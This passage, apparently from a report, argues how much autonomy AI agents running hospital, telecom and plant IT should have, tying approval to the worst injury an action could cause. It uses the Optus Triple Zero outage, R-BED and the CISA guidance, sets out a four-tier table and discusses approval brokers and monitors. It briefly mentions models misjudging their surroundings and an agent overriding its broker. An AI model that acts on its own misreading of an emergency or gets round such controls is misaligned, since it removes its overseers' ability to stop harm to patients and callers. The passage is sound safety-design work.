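10*w* + 3.6(1 − *w*) ≥ 6, so *w* ≥ 0.375

An organisation could choose such a weight, but it would be simpler to require human approval for anything that could kill someone, whatever the other terms are.

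The formula's treatment of irreversibility is also misleading here. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". That is true of a deleted file with a good backup, but restoring phone service, even with one command, does not undo the harm to someone whose ambulance never came. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who approved it. When people's safety depends on a service, the test is whether staff can undo the action before anyone gets hurt.

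He and Yu's system partly addresses this by letting an organisation require stronger checks for a type of action regardless of its score. Optus could have required human approval for all work on voice gateways, which would have sent the change to a person, but the score would have contributed nothing to that decision.

Other schemes omit injury too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's impact from 1 to 10 by the worst "financial or operational harm" it could do. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system scores 10. This scale makes sense for a bank, but a hospital using it would have no obvious way to rate an agent that could cause a death.

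None of these repairs would have corrected the recorded ratings. Someone who believes a change has no impact will enter zero for injury. Taking the highest term instead of the sum gives 2, which is still low. Any formula that relies on a person's belief about the consequences will give a wrong rating when that belief is wrong.

### Letting the worst answer decide

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, avoids sums altogether. This method for evaluating AI systems includes a register of possible consequences, with physical safety as one of twelve categories. It rates each from class 1 (low) to class 4 (severe), and safeguards can't lower the class. Six rules then decide how closely to monitor each way the system could cause harm. The first rule that fits determines the priority:

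1. **Top priority:** class 3 or 4, if nobody has shown that the safeguards work, the evidence is out of date or unresolved, or staff might notice a failure too late.
2. **Second priority, and never lower:** class 4 or irreversible harm, with proven safeguards, current evidence and fast detection.
3. **Second priority:** class 3, with proven safeguards and current evidence.
4. **Second priority:** class 2, if many people are exposed and the safeguards or evidence are weak.
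5. **Third priority:** any other class 2 harm, or class 1 with many people exposed and weak safeguards.
6. **Lowest priority:** everything else.

For the top priority level, Srivastava suggests checking for warning signs daily, having a person review them weekly and retesting the safeguards monthly. Permission to operate would last at most 90 days. For the lowest priority level, the checks would be monthly and the reviews annual.

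Based on its real dependencies, the Optus change is class 4 and staff would notice a failure too late, so the first rule applies and nothing else can offset it. The recorded ratings would instead give it the lowest priority. Srivastava sensibly treats an unknown detection time as a bad one, but detection time counts only for class 3 or 4 harms, so wrongly recording class 1 removes that precaution too. The ExxonMobil process would fail in the same way, since a reviewer who reads "no impact" would probably accept the risk.

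Srivastava designed these rules to direct monitoring, not to set an agent's autonomy, but two of the method's other requirements are useful for both. An unresolved question about a serious harm never counts as evidence of safety. A safeguard, including a human reviewer, counts only if tests have shown that it works. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method, and its worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. Letting the worst answer decide is better supported by the arithmetic than by evidence from practice.

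### AI near pumps and valves

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published the firmest official advice on AI that controls physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information.

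The agencies want a person involved before AI actively controls equipment, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the plant. Operators should set thresholds for switching back to conventional automation or manual control, and logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Such logs would also help investigators find out whether an agent had caused an injury.

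Models have improved greatly in the year since, so their tendency to invent things is a weaker objection than it was, but proving that a model is reliable enough remains hard. The best shutdown systems at safety integrity level 2 fail about once in every 1,000 times they are needed. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Unlike pressure switches, models change every few months, and each new version would need its own trials because it could behave differently.

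The advice to let data flow only out of the plant's control systems would have prevented the shutdown at Hatch, where an office computer could write to a control system. It would have done little to prevent the Colonial pipeline shutdown, which followed an attack on the business network. The guidance places language models mainly in business networks, where they can improve workflows and analyse data exported from the plant. That keeps them away from the plant's controls, but the plant may also depend on those business networks to operate.

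An example in the guidance shows how easy it is to describe a consequence too narrowly. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. The AI could also miss a failure, and the generator might then stop when people needed it. The example is simplified, but anyone who copied its risk entry would give the system too low a rating.

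The guidance is voluntary and covers only operational technology. It does not cover a hospital's login server or a phone company's firewall, so the organisations that run them need another way to decide what an agent may do.

### A table of tiers

An organisation can build a simple set of consequence tiers from five facts about an action: the worst injury it could cause through anything that depends on it, how soon that harm could occur, how quickly staff can undo the action, whether they have tested a fallback, and how many people it puts at risk.

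An agent's autonomy depends first on the worst injury a failure could plausibly cause. The agent can act alone if no injury is plausible, and within limits if only a minor injury is. If death or serious injury is plausible, the organisation applies the timing test, which compares the time needed to detect and recover from a failure with the time to harm. Recovery can be a tested undo or a tested fallback that lasts until the service returns, whichever is quicker. If staff can detect the failure and recover in time, the agent can work within limits. If they can't, the number of people at risk decides between the two strictest tiers. A reasonable dividing line is whether staff could watch over everyone in person during the change, which is possible for the patients on one ward but not for every caller in South Australia.

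| Tier | Which actions | What the agent may do | Rollout | Monitoring | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act alone** | No injury is plausible | Carry out the action | All at once, if staff can undo it | Ordinary alerts, with spot checks afterwards | None |
| **Act within limits** | Only minor injury is plausible, or a tested undo or fallback would prevent worse | Carry out the action within fixed limits on size and duration | A few machines first, with an automatic stop | Test the service that people use after each stage | A person approves the type of action in advance |
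| **Act after approval** | Death or serious injury is plausible, staff couldn't prevent it in time, and they can watch everyone at risk | Prepare the action, then carry it out once approved | One ward or site at a time | Staff watch the people at risk throughout | Someone responsible for the affected service approves each action |
| **Advise only** | The same, but too many people are at risk for staff to watch | Diagnose the problem and draft a plan | Split the change up, or start a fallback first | A separate team watches and can stop the work | One person from IT and one from the affected service approve, and a person carries it out |

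If nobody knows the answer to one of the questions, the organisation should assume the worst plausible answer until someone finds out. The table doesn't cover changes to a plant's safety functions, such as emergency shutdown systems, and an agent shouldn't have access to these functions at all.

An organisation should assign a consequence tier to a whole job, not to each command. A series of individually approved steps can add up to a serious failure, as He and Yu point out. At Optus, locking the gateway one night and upgrading the firewall the next might each have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that step.

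The lock belongs in the advise-only tier because it fails the timing test by hours and the gateway served far too many people to monitor. If engineers had first diverted the calls and confirmed that emergency calls were connecting through another gateway, the lock would have been much safer, and an agent could have applied it within limits. Doing the steps in a safe order lowers an action's tier more reliably than requiring another approval.

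The table can make a false answer easier to spot if staff have to write down their evidence, though it is no better than the formulas at correcting one. A colleague can check "emergency calls tested through the other gateway on 17 September, 2 minutes to switch" more easily than "low risk".

Testing the service after the change is the more dependable protection, whatever the rating. Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive said monitoring had shown nothing abnormal after the upgrade, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, but the data did show more calls failing. An agent given only the monitoring summary would have drawn the same wrong conclusion as the company. A single test call to Triple Zero through the locked gateway would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

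### An update, an isolated machine and a billing shutdown

The examples below apply the table to the hospital with 6,000 computers and to the fallbacks that staff tested in the login example. The times are illustrative.

| Action | Worst plausible harm | Time to harm | Tested undo or fallback | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update antivirus software on all 6,000 computers at once | Death | 5 minutes | Repair by hand, 30 hours | Advise only |
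| Update 60 ward computers, each with a spare beside it | Death | 5 minutes | Use the spare, 1 minute | Act within limits |
| Isolate a billing clerk's computer | No injury | None expected | Not needed | Act alone |
| Isolate the laboratory results server | Death | 1 hour | Results by phone within 30 minutes, for up to two days | Act within limits |
| Isolate the fetal heart display at a nurses' station | Death | A few minutes | None tested | Act after approval |
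| Shut down billing for four hours | Death | 1 day | Restart, 1 hour | Act within limits |
| Shut down billing with no restart date | Death | 1 day | None tested | Advise only |

**The antivirus update** falls into a lower consequence tier if the hospital installs it in stages. Updating every computer at once could disable the whole hospital, so the agent may only advise. If the update starts with 60 computers that have spares, a nurse whose screen goes blank can move to another computer, so the agent can proceed without asking. Several updates arrive every day, too many for anyone to review each one carefully, but a person can approve the procedure once, including the rules that the login server is updated last and that the rollout halts if updated computers stop responding.

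The spares have to be outside the first group, or the same faulty file will disable them too. Staff should also test the automatic undo on a computer without a network connection, because McAfee's repair tool failed in that situation.

**Isolating a machine** is harder because waiting can also hurt people. If ransomware doubles the number of infected computers every ten minutes, one infected computer becomes eight during a 30-minute wait for approval. The agent should disconnect a billing clerk's computer without waiting and explain afterward, since one person loses an hour's work if the alarm is false.

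The laboratory server is extremely important, but the agent may isolate it because staff have practised phoning results through. Without that practice, isolating the server would belong in the advise-only tier. Isolation should automatically trigger the phone procedure, because staff need to know immediately that results have stopped arriving.

An agent needs approval to isolate the display at the nurses' station, even though only a few patients depend on it. The bedside monitors may still work, as at Springhill. Isolating the display is probably safe if a midwife stays at each bedside, but the agent can't know whether enough midwives are free.

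**Shutting down billing** for a few hours is nearly always just an administrative problem. In a long failure like Change Healthcare's, some patients may have to pay for their own medicines, and someone with diabetes who can't afford insulin may be in danger within about a day. A four-hour shutdown with a tested restart leaves plenty of time to prevent this, but a shutdown with no restart date doesn't. The agent should therefore need a person's permission to extend the shutdown, and the limit should be in the software that carries out its commands, where the agent can't change it.

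A pipeline company couldn't simply copy the hospital's answer, because it may need its commercial systems to know where its fuel is going.

### When asking first does harm

Rating everything as dangerous would also cause harm. If an agent proposes 300 actions a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, the checking takes 50 hours a day, which is more than six full-time staff can do. Few hospitals have six engineers to spare, so security fixes would wait in the queue or people would approve them without reading them.

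Approving an agent's proposals without reading them is worse than it looks because everyone else assumes that somebody checked. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose judging an agent's autonomy by what its supervisors actually do. If the logs show that people accept nearly everything within seconds, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest, and Hsu and colleagues would classify it that way. They also suggest planting proposals that contain deliberate errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, and intercepting those proposals before they take effect.

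Such tests need many planted errors. If reviewers catch all 20 out of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% at the same confidence takes 29 catches in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. The errors also have to resemble real ones, such as a plan with a missing step, because a reviewer who notices an absurd command may still overlook a missing diversion.

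A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. If each misses 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%, but if the second simply trusts the first, both will miss the same 20%. The three Nokia reviewers who approved the wrong procedure were probably closer to the second case. The strictest tier therefore requires approval from two people who know different things. Someone from the ambulance service might not understand a gateway, but would probably ask where the emergency calls will go.

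The best way to reduce approvals is to move actions into a lower tier by making them safer. A spare computer on each ward or a practised phone procedure lets the agent do more without approval, and also protects patients from human errors and hardware failures. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so an agent that works well for a year can weaken the fallback that justified its autonomy. The hospital should repeat its drills and lower the agent's autonomy if the results get worse.

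Some emergencies leave no time for human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for tasks people cannot do fast enough, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, provided that separate safeguards are in place. They would require a person to approve restoring or reconfiguring a service, because a mistake could cause major harm. Hsu and colleagues write that an agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that hands control to a distracted person.

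Most IT emergencies lie between these extremes, and an organisation can decide in advance how to handle many of them. It might let an agent cut a server's internet connection, but not its link to the wards, when the agent detects files being encrypted. The people who run the affected service should agree to this beforehand and know which fallback to start. He and Yu recommend narrow emergency permissions that expire quickly, followed by a review of every use. When a permission expires, the agent should lose its authority to take further action, but the server shouldn't reconnect automatically, because the ransomware might still be running.

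Pre-approving emergency actions is risky because an agent may see an emergency where there is none, much as the models that Anthropic assessed misjudged their surroundings. A separate monitor should therefore trigger these actions, not the agent's own account of events. The hospital should also cap the number of machines an agent can isolate in an hour, because a false alarm that disconnects every ward would cause the disruption an attacker wants.

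He and Yu's design has another problem in an emergency. If the broker loses contact with the system that reports which permissions are still valid, it blocks all high-consequence actions so that an agent can't act on a withdrawn permission. But a network failure could cause the loss of contact, and repairing the network might itself be a high-consequence action. If a fault like the locked gateway at Optus also cut off the broker, an agent that had identified the fix could not apply it.

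Letting the agent override the broker would defeat the purpose of having one. An engineer needs a way into the system that doesn't depend on the agent, the broker or the failed network, and written instructions for undoing recent changes. The engineer also needs to have practised using both, unlike the BT team that had to switch the 999 service to its backup.
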